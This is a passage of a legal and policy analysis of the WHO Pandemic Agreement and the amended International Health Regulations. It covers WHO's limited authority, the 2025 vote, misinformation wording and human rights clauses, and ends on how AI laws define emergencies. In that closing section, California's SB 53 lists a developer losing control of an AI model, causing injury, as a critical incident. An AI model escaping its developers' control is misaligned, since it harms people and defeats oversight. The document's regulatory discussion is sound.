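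The words "ban or accept" mean that WHO cannot order a country either to close its border to travellers or to open it. Protection from an order to accept travellers is more useful to the many governments that have imposed travel bans against WHO's advice.

The negotiating draft that WHO issued on 30 October 2023 had an article on the Secretariat, but no clause denying WHO power over national measures. The next major draft, dated 7 March 2024, had the clause, but WHO (2024) did not say who had proposed it. Six national representatives, known as the Bureau, led the talks. According to Health Policy Watch's *New Pandemic Agreement Draft Lands*, the Bureau and its staff had only a week to turn many contradictory proposals into the March draft. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative American think tank, wrote in April that the clause was a response to "sovereignty concerns". That is probably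 right, but it does not show which government asked for the clause, if any single government did.

The wording hardly changed after that. In late March 2024 the European Union returned the draft with many edits, including some to the article on the Secretariat, but it did not change the clause. The final version refers to "national and/or domestic law" where the March draft had "domestic laws". The clause also moved from Article 24 to Article 22 as the treaty became shorter. Commentary from 2024 therefore often cites Article 24, which in the adopted text deals with other international agreements.

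Negotiators changed several other provisions that affect how far the treaty binds a government.

| Subject | October 2023 draft | March 2024 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on WHO's authority | None | Article 24.3 | Article 22.2 |
| Reservations | Not allowed | Allowed, except to certain articles still to be chosen | Allowed if compatible with the treaty's purpose |
| Finance | A fund with annual contributions from states | A pooled fund that could take voluntary contributions | No pooled fund, only a body to coordinate finance |
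| New annexes | Technical matters only, and binding only on states that accept them | Binding only on states that accept them | Technical annexes can also bind states that do not object |

The changes on reservations and finance gave governments more freedom than the clause did, because they removed real constraints. The change on annexes reduces governments' freedom.

### What the clause does in law

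The clause takes no power away from WHO, because no other article lets the Secretariat order national measures. The Secretariat's main tasks under the treaty are to support the states' meetings, give technical help on request, convene a supply network and coordinate the sharing of pathogens. The clause is a rule of interpretation, so it matters only if somebody claims that another article gives WHO more power than the article appears to give.

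The clause defeats two possible arguments that WHO has power over national measures. First, the preamble recognises WHO as "the directing and coordinating authority on international health work", a phrase taken from WHO's Constitution, and someone could read "directing" as giving orders. Second, international courts have accepted that an organisation can have powers its treaty does not mention if it needs them to do its job.

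The clause also limits a more open-ended provision. Under the first paragraph of Article 22, the Secretariat must perform any other functions given to it by the Conference of the Parties, where the states that join the treaty will meet. Without the second paragraph, the Conference might have tried to use this provision to let the Director-General impose a travel ban.

The clause does not mention the Conference's powers. Article 19 tells the Conference to take "the decisions necessary to promote" the treaty's "effective implementation". A critic could argue that the states denied the Secretariat the power to order lockdowns but left the Conference free to order them.

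The rest of the treaty gives that argument little support. On prevention and surveillance, the Conference can adopt only guidelines, recommendations and other non-binding measures. A separate mechanism for helping states carry out the treaty can make only non-binding recommendations. Amendments bind only the states that accept them, so it would be strange if the Conference could impose a lockdown on a state that objects by an ordinary decision.

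A state's silence counts as consent only for technical annexes. For an annex of a "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative nature", the Conference may choose a faster procedure, under which the annex binds every party that does not refuse it in writing within six months. Most states now have ten months to reject an amendment to the Regulations. A lockdown mandate would not fit the description of a technical annex, and any state could refuse it. But the Conference decides when to use the procedure, and a government could miss the deadline. Negotiators could have completely ruled out a mandate that binds a state through its silence by naming the Conference in the clause. They may have seen no need, since the Conference consists of the governments themselves.

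The clause does not change the Regulations, because it covers only what the Pandemic Agreement provides. Under Article 24, the Agreement also does not affect rights and duties under other agreements. The Director-General can therefore still declare a PHEIC and recommend travel restrictions. The clause would not prevent the Health Assembly from later making such recommendations binding, as some states proposed in 2022. Article 24 also provides that states should interpret the two texts as compatible, but interpretation could not cancel an explicit amendment.

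The clause also does not release states from their duties to each other under the treaty, because those duties do not depend on an order by WHO. Each party must, for example, draw up plans for preventing pandemics, subject to its own laws and resources.

The contracts with manufacturers are a harder case, because a decision by the Director-General will trigger them, and an opponent could call that decision an order. But the companies will have signed the contracts in advance, and the emergency adds little to what governments must do. Governments "should avoid" keeping unnecessarily large national stockpiles, for instance, which is weaker than a duty.

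### The vote of May 2025

Negotiators agreed on the full text in the early hours of 16 April 2025. The United States had stopped taking part after the Trump administration announced that the country would leave WHO. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that some observers thought the US absence made the final talks more constructive. Because everyone in the room had accepted the text, the Assembly should have been able to adopt the treaty without a vote.

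Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote on the Pandemic Agreement. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, said the treaty "violates the principle of the sovereignty of member states" and interferes disproportionately with human rights, according to TASR's *World Health Assembly Approves Pandemic Agreement, Slovakia Abstains* (2025). On 19 May, in one of the World Health Assembly's main committees, 124 states voted for the treaty, none voted against, 11 abstained and 46 were absent. The treaty needed 83 votes, two thirds of those cast. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

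Third World Network lists the abstaining states, citing unnamed sources, and reports the reasons that most of them gave.

| State | Reason for abstaining |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | Sovereignty and fundamental rights; missing annex; overlap with the Regulations |
| Italy | States' sovereignty over public health |
| Russia | Attempts during the talks to make the treaty a tool of coercion and of industry lobbying |
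| Iran | No binding commitments on access to medical products or on technology transfer |
| Paraguay | Unclear responsibilities, governance and finance |
| Poland | Had not finished its domestic review |
| Bulgaria, Israel | Concerns about the annex |
| Guatemala, Jamaica, Netherlands | None reported |

Only Slovakia and Italy clearly objected on grounds of sovereignty, though Russia's complaint about coercion comes close. Iran thought the treaty bound rich countries too little, which is the opposite of the sovereignty campaigners' complaint. Jamaica had welcomed the treaty on behalf of its region, so its abstention is hard to read as opposition.

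Slovakia's most specific complaint was that the treaty did not specify whether its own obligations or those in the Regulations take precedence. Article 24 largely resolves this because it leaves states' duties under the Regulations unaffected, so the Regulations would presumably prevail in a conflict. The clause on WHO's authority is not relevant here, since the complaint is about two sets of duties rather than an order from the Director-General. According to Third World Network, Slovakia had not raised any of its concerns during the years of negotiation.

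### Whether the clause reassured anyone

The clause gave governments that supported the treaty an easy reply to their critics. Hungary, whose government was close to President Trump, told the committee that the treaty did not infringe on sovereignty (Cullinan, 2025, *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*). We cannot tell how many of the 124 states would have voted differently without the clause. No government voted against the treaty, but the one most likely to had already left the talks.

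The clause did not persuade determined opponents. Cullinan reports that many of Trump's supporters still called the treaty a "power grab" by WHO more than a year after negotiators had added the clause. Fico's objection was just as general, and he did not have to explain which article infringed Slovakia's sovereignty. In July 2025 the American government warned that WHO could order lockdowns under the amended Regulations, which the clause does not cover.

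The Heritage Foundation's criticism of the draft was more specific. It counted the clause in the draft's favour but objected to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries usually carry heavier duties. Negotiators later dropped that phrase. The foundation also complained that the draft depended on the good faith of governments, which it said China had not shown over COVID-19. The adopted text still depends on good faith. States can take a dispute to arbitration only if both sides agree, and the mechanism for helping states carry out the treaty must be "non-punitive". Limiting WHO's power does not address this objection, because the remedy would be stronger enforcement against governments.

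### The missing annex

States cannot yet sign the treaty. The March 2024 draft would have opened it for signature as soon as the Assembly adopted it, but under Article 31 of the final text, states must wait until the Assembly has also adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex will set terms for countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and for users of this material to share the resulting vaccines, tests, treatments and money.

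Developing countries want recipients to sign a binding contract when they obtain the material, because they fear that companies will otherwise use it and share nothing. Developed countries have been reluctant to require this, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan's Third World Network article *WHA79* (2026). The European Union argues that the system must encourage research and attract private companies, according to the Health Policy Watch article *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

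The working group on the annex was due to present its result to the Assembly in May 2026, but after six formal meetings it had not agreed on a text. The Assembly gave it until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if states agreed sooner. Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish within the year, but after three more rounds of talks, the latest in November, states reaffirmed May 2027 as their aim, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

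Once the Assembly adopts the annex, states can sign the treaty and then ratify it. It will enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, whereas the March 2024 draft required only 40 ratifications. Greenup and colleagues think ratification could take years. They also point out that the Assembly made no plan for the talks on the annex failing, and that such a failure could block the treaty indefinitely.

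Neither the clause denying WHO power over national measures nor the articles that someone might cite to claim that power will have legal effect until the treaty enters into force. The resolution that adopted the treaty urges states to follow the treaty's relevant provisions voluntarily if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency before then.

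## Provisions on misinformation

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, but since September 2025 a short phrase in Annex 1 of the amended Regulations has required most states to be able to deal with false information about health risks. Switzerland made a reservation because of this requirement, and the United States objected to it when rejecting the amendments.

### How false information became part of an outbreak

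David Rothkopf, an American foreign policy writer, coined the word "infodemic" in a Washington Post column about SARS in May 2003. He argued that a few facts mixed with rumour and fear had done damage out of proportion to the disease.

WHO adopted the word "infodemic" on 2 February 2020, three days after it declared the COVID-19 emergency. It defined the term as an overabundance of information, some accurate and some not, that makes it hard for people to find reliable guidance. Two weeks later, Tedros told the Munich Security Conference that WHO was fighting an infodemic as well as an epidemic.

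WHO had a practical reason to care about rumours, because people act on them, and a rumour that keeps patients away from a clinic can help a disease spread. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of them because they had heard that alcohol protected against the coronavirus. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, some people believed that outsiders had invented the disease to make money, and armed groups attacked treatment centres.

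WHO therefore began to handle rumours somewhat as it handles outbreaks. Its staff tracked what people were asking and posting online, known as social listening, and tried to answer false claims before they spread widely. In May 2020 the Health Assembly called on states, in a non-binding resolution, to give the public reliable information about COVID-19 and to counter misinformation and disinformation.

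The comparison with disease is imperfect because false claims are harder to recognize than viruses, which a laboratory can usually identify. No test can quickly show whether a claim about a new disease is false, and even experts may be wrong in the first weeks.

### The words added to Annex 1

The 2005 text of Annex 1 did not mention risk communication, which means telling people about a danger and how to protect themselves, but WHO included it when monitoring states' core capacities. The 2024 amendments added it to the annex. Each state must now develop, strengthen and maintain core capacities at the national level for "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". The same list includes laboratory analysis, logistics and the deployment of specialist staff.

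The same words appear in the list for the intermediate level, such as a province, in countries that have one. They describe one of the areas in which officials at that level must coordinate with and support local services. The list for the local level does not mention misinformation, though it does require local services to involve communities in preparing for health risks.

Article 1 defines neither misinformation nor disinformation. Misinformation commonly means false information shared in good faith, and disinformation means falsehoods spread to deceive. The difference matters because a government has a better case for acting against a seller of fake cures than against a worried parent who repeats a rumour. Annex 1 treats the two alike. It also leaves open who decides that a claim is false, and whether "addressing" it means publishing a correction or removing the claim.

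### Earlier proposals for the Regulations

Two of the proposals that states submitted in 2022 used stronger language. One would have amended Article 44, on cooperation between states. According to the compilation WHO published that November, states would have helped each other in "countering the dissemination of false and unreliable information" about health events and control measures, including in the media and on social networks. A parallel paragraph would have given WHO the task of helping states counter such information.

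The unnamed proposer was probably Russia. WHO's list of submissions shows that Russia proposed amendments on behalf of the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of former Soviet states. A neighbouring item in Article 44 calls the Regulations "these Rules", as their Russian title does. Russia had also made it a crime, in April 2020, to spread knowingly false information about threats to public safety, including epidemics.

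This proposal differed from the adopted text in two ways that matter for free speech. It targeted the *dissemination* of information, which suggests stopping people from publishing. It also covered "unreliable" information, which could include a true report from a source the government distrusts. But it would not have forced any state to censor, because states would have helped each other only on request and as far as they could.

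The other proposal, also unnamed in the compilation, concerned Annex 1. It called for using communication channels "to communicate the risk, countering misinformation and dis-information". The adopted wording is similar, but the negotiators replaced "countering" with the milder "addressing". They rejected the proposal for Article 44, so the amended Regulations do not mention the media or social networks in connection with misinformation.

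### The Pandemic Agreement's communication article

The early drafts of the Pandemic Agreement came from the Bureau. Its first full draft, of February 2023, committed states to "tackle" false and misleading information as well as misinformation and disinformation. It also encouraged each state to use social listening to find out which false claims were circulating, and to design public messages against them. The draft of October 2023 changed "tackle" to "combat". Another 2023 draft defined "infodemic" and listed mistrust of health authorities among its effects.

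The corresponding article of the adopted treaty, Article 16, which WHO published in May 2025, contains none of this. Each party must, "as appropriate", take measures to strengthen the public's understanding of science and pandemics. It must also improve access to accurate and timely information, including on the safety and effectiveness of medical products. A second paragraph requires research on what makes people more or less willing to follow health measures and to trust scientists and health agencies. WHO may give technical support if a state asks.

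The final text mentions misinformation only in the preamble, which recognises the importance of building trust and sharing information in good time to prevent misinformation, disinformation and stigma. The preamble creates no duty, and the method it describes is for governments to publish more rather than to restrict what citizens publish. The negotiators may have dropped the stronger language to avoid a dispute over free speech, or because the amended Regulations already dealt with the subject.

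The disputed words on misinformation are therefore in the text that already binds most states. The treaty that drew more public anger has no operative rule on the subject.

### The case against the wording

An undefined duty to address false information gives a government an internationally approved reason to silence people who contradict it. The government will usually decide what is false, even though it is often a party to the dispute, such as when citizens claim it is hiding deaths. It can also be honestly mistaken during an outbreak.

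WHO itself made such a mistake on 28 March 2020, when it posted on social media, as a fact check, that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and advised people to keep one metre apart and clean surfaces. In July, more than 200 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise that the virus could travel through the air. WHO then accepted that this was possible in some settings. In 2021 it told the public that people could catch the virus by breathing it in, including in crowded and badly ventilated rooms.

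The mistake affected what people did, because someone who believes a virus travels only in heavy droplets will wipe tables and may not open a window. WHO had also labelled the view that the virus was airborne as misinformation. In April 2020 the head of YouTube said that the site would remove content that went against WHO's recommendations. A platform that strictly applied such a policy could have taken down accurate warnings.

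The treatment of Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, shows how a government can abuse a rule against false reports. On 30 December 2019 he told fellow doctors in a private chat group that seven patients from a local market had SARS. On 3 January 2020 police made him sign a reprimand that accused him of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed public order. Chinese law allowed the police to punish people who disturbed public order by spreading rumours or false reports of an epidemic. Li later caught COVID-19 and died on 7 February. In March a central government investigation found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

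Li's message was partly wrong, because the disease was not SARS. But it was right about what mattered to other doctors, which was that they needed to protect themselves. A rule against all inaccurate statements would have prohibited his message.

His case also shows a conflict within the Regulations, which depend partly on unofficial reports like those from Wuhan. If governments punish early and imperfect warnings, WHO will receive fewer of them.

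### Capacity and censorship

Supporters of the wording can reply that it requires a capacity for risk communication, not censorship. The words "addressing misinformation and disinformation" come after "including", so they describe one part of that capacity. A health ministry would naturally communicate about a false claim by answering it. No article requires a state to delete a post, punish its author or follow WHO's view of what is true. Article 3 also requires states to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms, including freedom of expression, when they carry out the Regulations.

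This is the better reading of the text. The abuses of 2020 also did not depend on the new words in Annex 1, since China reprimanded Li and Russia passed its criminal law without them.

But the reply does not fully meet the objection, which is more about what a government could use the words to excuse than about what they require. A ministry that blocks critical websites could list this as part of its core capacity. Other states could argue that it had breached Article 3, but the Regulations have no court or complaints body that a blogger could turn to. The negotiators could have reduced the risk with a few more words, for instance by requiring states to address misinformation "by providing accurate information", as the treaty's preamble suggests.

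### Switzerland's reservation

Switzerland accepted the amendments on 10 July 2025 with a reservation to both uses of the phrase in Annex 1. It wrote that it would continue its "objective and evidence-based activities regarding risks" under its Epidemics Act, with strict regard for freedom of expression, the media and science, and cited the three articles of its constitution that protect these freedoms.

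*Federal Council approves the amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council's press release of 20 June, explains the decision. The Epidemics Act requires the government to inform the public about communicable diseases, for example by publishing case numbers and practical advice. But Switzerland has no specific legal basis for addressing misinformation and disinformation.

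This explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's other statements. The Swiss Federal Council said in the same release that Switzerland already had the required capacities and did not need to change its laws. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health says that each country is free to build core capacities within its own legal framework, and that Switzerland's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights protect free expression at all times. On that view, Switzerland could have accepted the phrase and met the duty by publishing accurate information, as it already did.

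Domestic politics probably played a part. In the government's public consultation, held from November 2024 to February 2025, almost all the cantons and most political parties supported the amendments, but some individuals and associations opposed them. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate maintains confidence in the WHO* reports that the upper house voted 26 to 11 against a motion by the People's Party to reject the amended Regulations and put them to a popular vote. With the reservation, the government answered the critics' free-speech argument while keeping the other amendments.

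The Swiss government's worry about the missing legal basis also supports the objectors in one respect, because it shows that the government thought the words might require more than ordinary public information. If a government that favours the amendments can read the phrase that way, the wording is less clear than its defenders suggest.

The letters that WHO published with the amended Regulations on 19 September 2025 include a protest by Greece about a Turkish statement on shipping, but no objection to the Swiss reservation. A later challenge would have needed support from a third of the States Parties, and the case would have been weak because the Regulations had served their purpose for eighteen years without mentioning misinformation.

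### The American complaint

The United States raised the same subject when it rejected all the amendments. In the joint statement that HHS published, Kennedy and Rubio objected that the amendments suggest countries develop capabilities that "jeopardize management and dissemination controls over public health information". They warned that this could stifle "valuable scientific debate". The rest of the statement makes clear that they objected to the amendments for encouraging controls on information, although the first quotation literally means that the amendments endanger those controls.

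Kennedy was more direct in the accompanying HHS press release, saying that the amendments "open the door" to the "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the COVID-19 pandemic. His complaint had some background in the United States, where officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about the disease. Two states and several individuals sued, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

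The American experience gives reason to fear official pressure on platforms in general, but it does not show that Annex 1 would have added to that pressure. Annex 1 gives American officials no powers, and the constitution's protection of free speech would still have applied. Health Policy Watch quotes Tedros's reply that the United States had played an active role in negotiating the amendments, although that was under the previous administration. If the phrase on misinformation had been the main problem, the Trump administration could have made a reservation like Switzerland's.

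### What a state must do

Annex 1 uses the verb "shall", so the phrase requires states to be able to address misinformation. A state needs officials who can notice when a false claim is affecting people's health, check it against the evidence, and publish an answer that the people concerned will see and trust. For example, if a rumour spread that an Ebola vaccine caused infertility, a health ministry could send doctors to speak on local radio and brief religious leaders.

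A state can comply without passing a law against false statements, asking a platform to remove anything, or monitoring private messages. The duty falls on governments, so companies and citizens have no new obligations.

The phrase in Annex 1 also does not authorise restrictions on speech. A government that wants to punish or block false claims needs legal authority under its own law and must respect its human rights obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression to protect public health, but only if they are provided for by law and necessary. A government could not show that a restriction is necessary by citing Annex 1 alone, because it can build the required capacity without restricting speech.

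As worded, the duty can cover official mistakes as well as the public's. A health ministry that discovers its own advice was wrong, as WHO's was on airborne spread, also addresses misinformation by correcting that advice.

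## Human rights wording in the Regulations and the proposal to replace it

Article 3(1) requires states to implement the Regulations "with full respect for the dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms of persons". This duty applies when states deal with false information, as it does to quarantine, vaccination and border checks. In 2022 India proposed deleting the quoted words, but the 2024 amendments kept them.

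The 1969 Regulations had no human rights clause. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* (Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2024) links the clause's introduction to SARS, when governments used sweeping isolation, quarantine and surveillance. The draft revision that WHO released afterwards was the first to mention human rights.

"Full respect" for human rights allows some restrictions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states limit freedom of movement and expression to protect public health. In 1984 a group of legal experts wrote the Siracusa Principles on when such limits are acceptable. Under these principles, a restriction must have a basis in law, meet a pressing need, be proportionate to a legitimate aim and be the least restrictive means available. A quarantine that passes these tests is compatible with Article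 3, even though it confines people who may turn out to be healthy.

### The specific protections

Other articles turn the general principle into rules that a border official can apply.

| Article | What it requires | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Informed consent before any medical examination, vaccination or other health measure, and the least intrusive examination that will serve the purpose | Article 31 allows compulsion in some cases |
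| 31 | No invasive examination or vaccination as a general condition of entry | A state may require them to find out whether a risk exists, from people seeking residence, or under Article 43 |
| 32 | Courtesy, regard for travellers' gender, culture and religion, and food, lodging and medical care for those in quarantine | Protects only travellers |
| 42 | Transparent and non-discriminatory health measures | Does not define discrimination |
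| 45 | Confidential treatment of personal health data received from another state or WHO | A state may disclose data where this is essential for managing a risk |

The rule on consent does not fully protect travellers who refuse. If a traveller refuses an examination or vaccination that the state is entitled to require, the state can deny entry. If there is evidence of an imminent public health risk, it can also compel the traveller to undergo the least invasive examination that would work, a vaccination, or isolation. To compel a traveller, the state must have authority under its own law and do only what is necessary to control the risk.

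Most of these rules protect people who cross borders. Article 32 does not protect someone whose own government seals off their apartment block. That person has to rely mainly on Article 3 and the ban on discrimination in Article 42. The government could reply that it imposed the lockdown under national law and was not implementing the Regulations, but that reply is weak if the outbreak could spread abroad, because the Regulations require states to be able to respond to such outbreaks.

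The general clause also covers situations that the drafters did not list. ASIL's *International Health Regulations*, an early commentary on the 2005 text, took it to mean that researchers may not weaken protections for the people they study during an outbreak. Forman and colleagues criticize the Regulations for neglecting economic and social rights, such as the rights to food, education and work, which a long lockdown can badly damage. But they argue that Article 3 can and should protect these rights too. Its wording supports their argument, since it refers to human rights without singling out any kind.

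### India's proposal

In November 2022, WHO published a compilation of proposals that included a new version of Article 3(1). The compilation does not name the sponsor, but Forman and colleagues identify it as India. The new version would have removed the phrase on dignity, human rights and freedoms. States would instead have implemented the Regulations "based on the principles of equity, inclusivity, coherence" and in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities, the idea that richer countries should carry heavier duties.

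India wanted the Regulations to take account of countries' social and economic development, according to Down To Earth's *Country sought intermediate public health alert for outbreaks yet to be declared*. It had pursued similar aims in October 2020, when it and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products so that more countries could make them. Third World Network lists Bangladesh, Malaysia and the African states among the others that sought changes to Article 3.

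These aims explain what India wanted to add better than what it wanted to remove. Equity and human rights can appear in the same article, and another proposal in the compilation would have put equity and solidarity in a new fifth paragraph. India may have seen the old phrase as a general statement that it could replace with something more useful to poorer countries. It may also have preferred principles on how states treat each other to one on how a state treats its own people.

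The deletion would mainly have harmed people who stay at home. The specific protections for travellers would have remained, and states would still have been bound by their human rights treaties. But governments could have argued that states had deliberately removed human rights from the principles of the Regulations.

### How the committee and the critics responded

The Review Committee, whose report WHO published in February 2023, "strongly recommends" keeping the phrase. It calls the inclusion of human rights a major improvement on the 1969 rules and notes that treaties many States Parties have joined already define the terms clearly. "Coherence" would have needed a definition. The committee adds that the phrase helps states apply the articles on health measures and recommendations.

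The committee thought that adding text on equity, inclusivity, coherence and solidarity would improve the Regulations. But it urged caution about differentiated responsibilities, and some members doubted that the concept suited public health emergencies. Third World Network argued that accepting the committee's report as a whole would preserve existing inequities. Even if that is true, it does not justify India's proposal to delete the human rights wording, because the committee supported adding equity while keeping that wording.

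Forman and colleagues agreed with the committee that neither principle can replace the other. Equity, as the amendments use it, mostly concerns relations between states, while human rights belong to individuals and groups, who can invoke them against their own government. A rich country that sends vaccines to a poor one promotes equity, but the receiving government can still deny them to a minority.

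Forman and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the committee, which they thought had treated human rights as little more than an aid to interpretation. African states had proposed amending Article 2 so that health measures must also avoid unnecessary interference with human rights. The committee responded favourably, noting that isolation, quarantine and school closures limit people's rights and should be temporary and proportionate. Forman and colleagues describe this as an isolated comment and point out that the proposal differed little from the existing rules. States did not adopt the proposal.

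Campaigners against WHO often cited the proposed deletion as evidence that the organisation planned to abolish human rights. They read the proposal correctly, but a government had written it, not WHO, and the committee advising WHO's members opposed it.

Silvia Behrendt, a former legal consultant to WHO on the Regulations, and Amrei Müller, a human rights lawyer, made a more careful case against the package in Opinio Juris. They did not discuss India's proposed deletion, but objected that states had given little thought to how the proposals as a whole would affect privacy, free expression and consent to medical treatment. They also wanted WHO itself to be accountable for the emergencies it declares and the advice it gives, and cited Article 3(1) as one source of its human rights responsibilities. They claimed that nobody had thoroughly proven the COVID-19 vaccines safe and effective, which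 large clinical trials contradict, but their argument about WHO's accountability does not depend on that claim.

Some people in India also opposed the amendments. Counterview (2023) reports on a letter whose signatories, including an epidemiologist and a senior advocate, complained that Parliament had not discussed the amendments. They believed that the amendments and the planned pandemic treaty violated India's constitution.

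### The text that states adopted

According to Third World Network, the officials leading the negotiations proposed in 2024 to keep the existing phrase and add that implementation "shall promote equity and solidarity among States Parties". The adopted text omits "among States Parties", which makes it easier to argue that equity also applies between people within a country, such as a city's residents and its migrant workers.

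India did not get the human rights wording deleted or a reference to differentiated responsibilities added, but it did get equity included as a principle. India's Health Ministry welcomed the result as an instrument that "seeks to operationalize equity". Phelan and Gostin regard equity and solidarity as new principles for interpreting the Regulations. States must promote these two principles in addition to respecting human rights, so the principles do not reduce the protection of individuals.

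### Evidence from COVID-19

Forman and colleagues argue that many governments disregarded the rights provisions during the pandemic. They cite travel bans, states' refusal to accept COVID-19 tests from countries in the Global South, and vaccination requirements for travellers from countries that had hardly any vaccine. Their article is a legal analysis and does not count violations, so it is better evidence that abuses occurred than of how common they were.

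The complaint about tests is strong. Article 42 prohibits discrimination, so a government that accepts a test result from one country but refuses the same kind of test from another needs evidence that the second country's tests are less reliable.

The case against vaccine certificates is less clear. Forman and colleagues consider that requiring them for international travel breached the Regulations and went against WHO's guidance. But Article 31 lets a state require proof of vaccination as an additional health measure if the requirement meets the conditions in Article 43. The requirement was therefore easier to defend when vaccination seemed to prevent transmission, before studies showed that vaccinated people could still spread the virus. It was also easier to defend if travellers without access to a vaccine could take a test instead.

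Breaches are easier to identify when the rule is precise. In early 2021 China tested some arriving travellers with anal swabs. Article 1 classes inserting an instrument into the body as invasive, and Article 23 allows only non-invasive examinations as a routine check on arrival. China could have argued that it needed the swabs to detect infection, but most countries managed with nose or throat swabs. Japan complained that the tests had caused some of its citizens psychological distress and asked China to exempt Japanese citizens, but China did not immediately agree.

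Another example is the cost of quarantine. Article 40 prohibits states from charging travellers for it, except those seeking residence. In February 2021 England began charging adults arriving from high-risk countries £1,750 each for ten days in a quarantine hotel. On its face, this broke the rule even if the quarantine itself was justified.

### Who can enforce these rights

Individuals cannot bring a complaint under the Regulations. The nearest thing to a personal claim is Article 45, which lets people ask WHO for the data it holds about them and have errors corrected. Otherwise a traveller needs a government to take up the case, as Japan did over the swabs and Mexico did in 2009 when China confined Mexican citizens. Other governments have much less reason to help someone mistreated by their own state.

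Even a government willing to bring a dispute has few options, because arbitration needs the other state's consent. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the Health Assembly, where other governments would decide it, and many of them may have taken similar measures. Forman and colleagues call the system underused and too centred on states.

The Regulations also do not require anyone to check a measure's effect on human rights before it starts. The Director-General does not have to assess this before issuing recommendations, and the National IHR Authority that each state must now have does not have to review it. Officials who know the Regulations may also have little influence. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) includes an interview with Seif Al-Abri, who ran disease control at Oman's health ministry. On 3 February 2020 he told a government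 committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

People did obtain remedies under other laws. In April 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, asked Australia to ensure the prompt return of two citizens stranded in the United States. The Committee was still considering their case. A year later New Zealand's High Court, applying the country's Bill of Rights Act, ruled that the system for allocating quarantine places had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to enter New Zealand. The court accepted that compulsory quarantine itself was justified.

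Article 3 can support such claims, for example when a judge interprets a quarantine law that implements the Regulations. But its weight depends on national law, and people in countries with weak courts, who may need it most, are the least likely to benefit.

### Why an open-ended trigger needs a rights clause

The 1951 rules didn't mention travellers' rights, but gave travellers some protection by setting fixed limits on what states could do. Those limits disappeared with the list. Under the open definition of an emergency, officials may face a threat whose severity they don't yet know, and use measures that no drafter considered, such as tracking people's phones. A general duty to respect human rights can still apply in these situations.

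Another reason is the number of people affected. Plotkin, a legal officer at WHO, observed in 2007 that the new Regulations were so broad that they were certain to apply to vast numbers of travellers every year.

Behrendt and Müller would rather allow the Director-General to declare an emergency only for a severe disease. This would prevent some unnecessary alarms, but it could delay a declaration in the first weeks, when nobody knows how many infected people will die. Under a rights clause, WHO can declare an emergency before the severity is known, and each government must still show that any particular restriction is proportionate to what it knows about the danger.

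The objection is that a clause nobody enforces may do harm by reassuring people. A government can point to Article 3 when it seeks support for wide emergency powers, then ignore it once it has them. Forman and colleagues make a similar point about Article 42, which they say is not very enforceable. WHO has suggested that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply, but Forman and colleagues reply that WHO is often the one left isolated.

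This argument gives good reason not to rely on the clause, but little reason to delete it. Without Article 3, people under quarantine at home would have lost a standard they could cite, without gaining a remedy. The experience of COVID-19 suggests that precise rules, such as the ban on charging for quarantine, at least make a breach hard to deny, and that independent courts can act on it.

Forman and colleagues propose connecting the Regulations to the UN's human rights bodies, which already question governments about their records, and allowing individuals and civil society groups to bring claims. States that refused to let a committee overrule their travel bans are unlikely to accept binding rulings on quarantine, but they might agree to report on their emergency measures to bodies they already answer to. Those bodies usually take years to reach a decision, so a person facing two weeks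 in a quarantine hotel would still need a national court that could hear the case within days.

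## How AI laws and proposals define an emergency

As of late November 2026, no international body can declare an AI emergency. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which only writes assessments, and a yearly forum where governments discuss AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident should become an international matter. Existing laws mostly settle the narrower question of when a company must tell a regulator that something has gone wrong.

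Some bodies could use their existing powers to respond to certain AI events. WHO's Director-General could declare a PHEIC if someone used AI to design a pathogen that threatened to spread abroad, because the Regulations cover disease from any source. A cyberattack that closed hospitals in ten countries would not qualify, because it would not spread disease. The UN Security Council could treat an AI event as a threat to peace, but the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, can each veto its decisions.

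The European Union's AI Act comes closer to creating an emergency power. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the Union. The Commission can then require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but only within the EU market.

### California and New York

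California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
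- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
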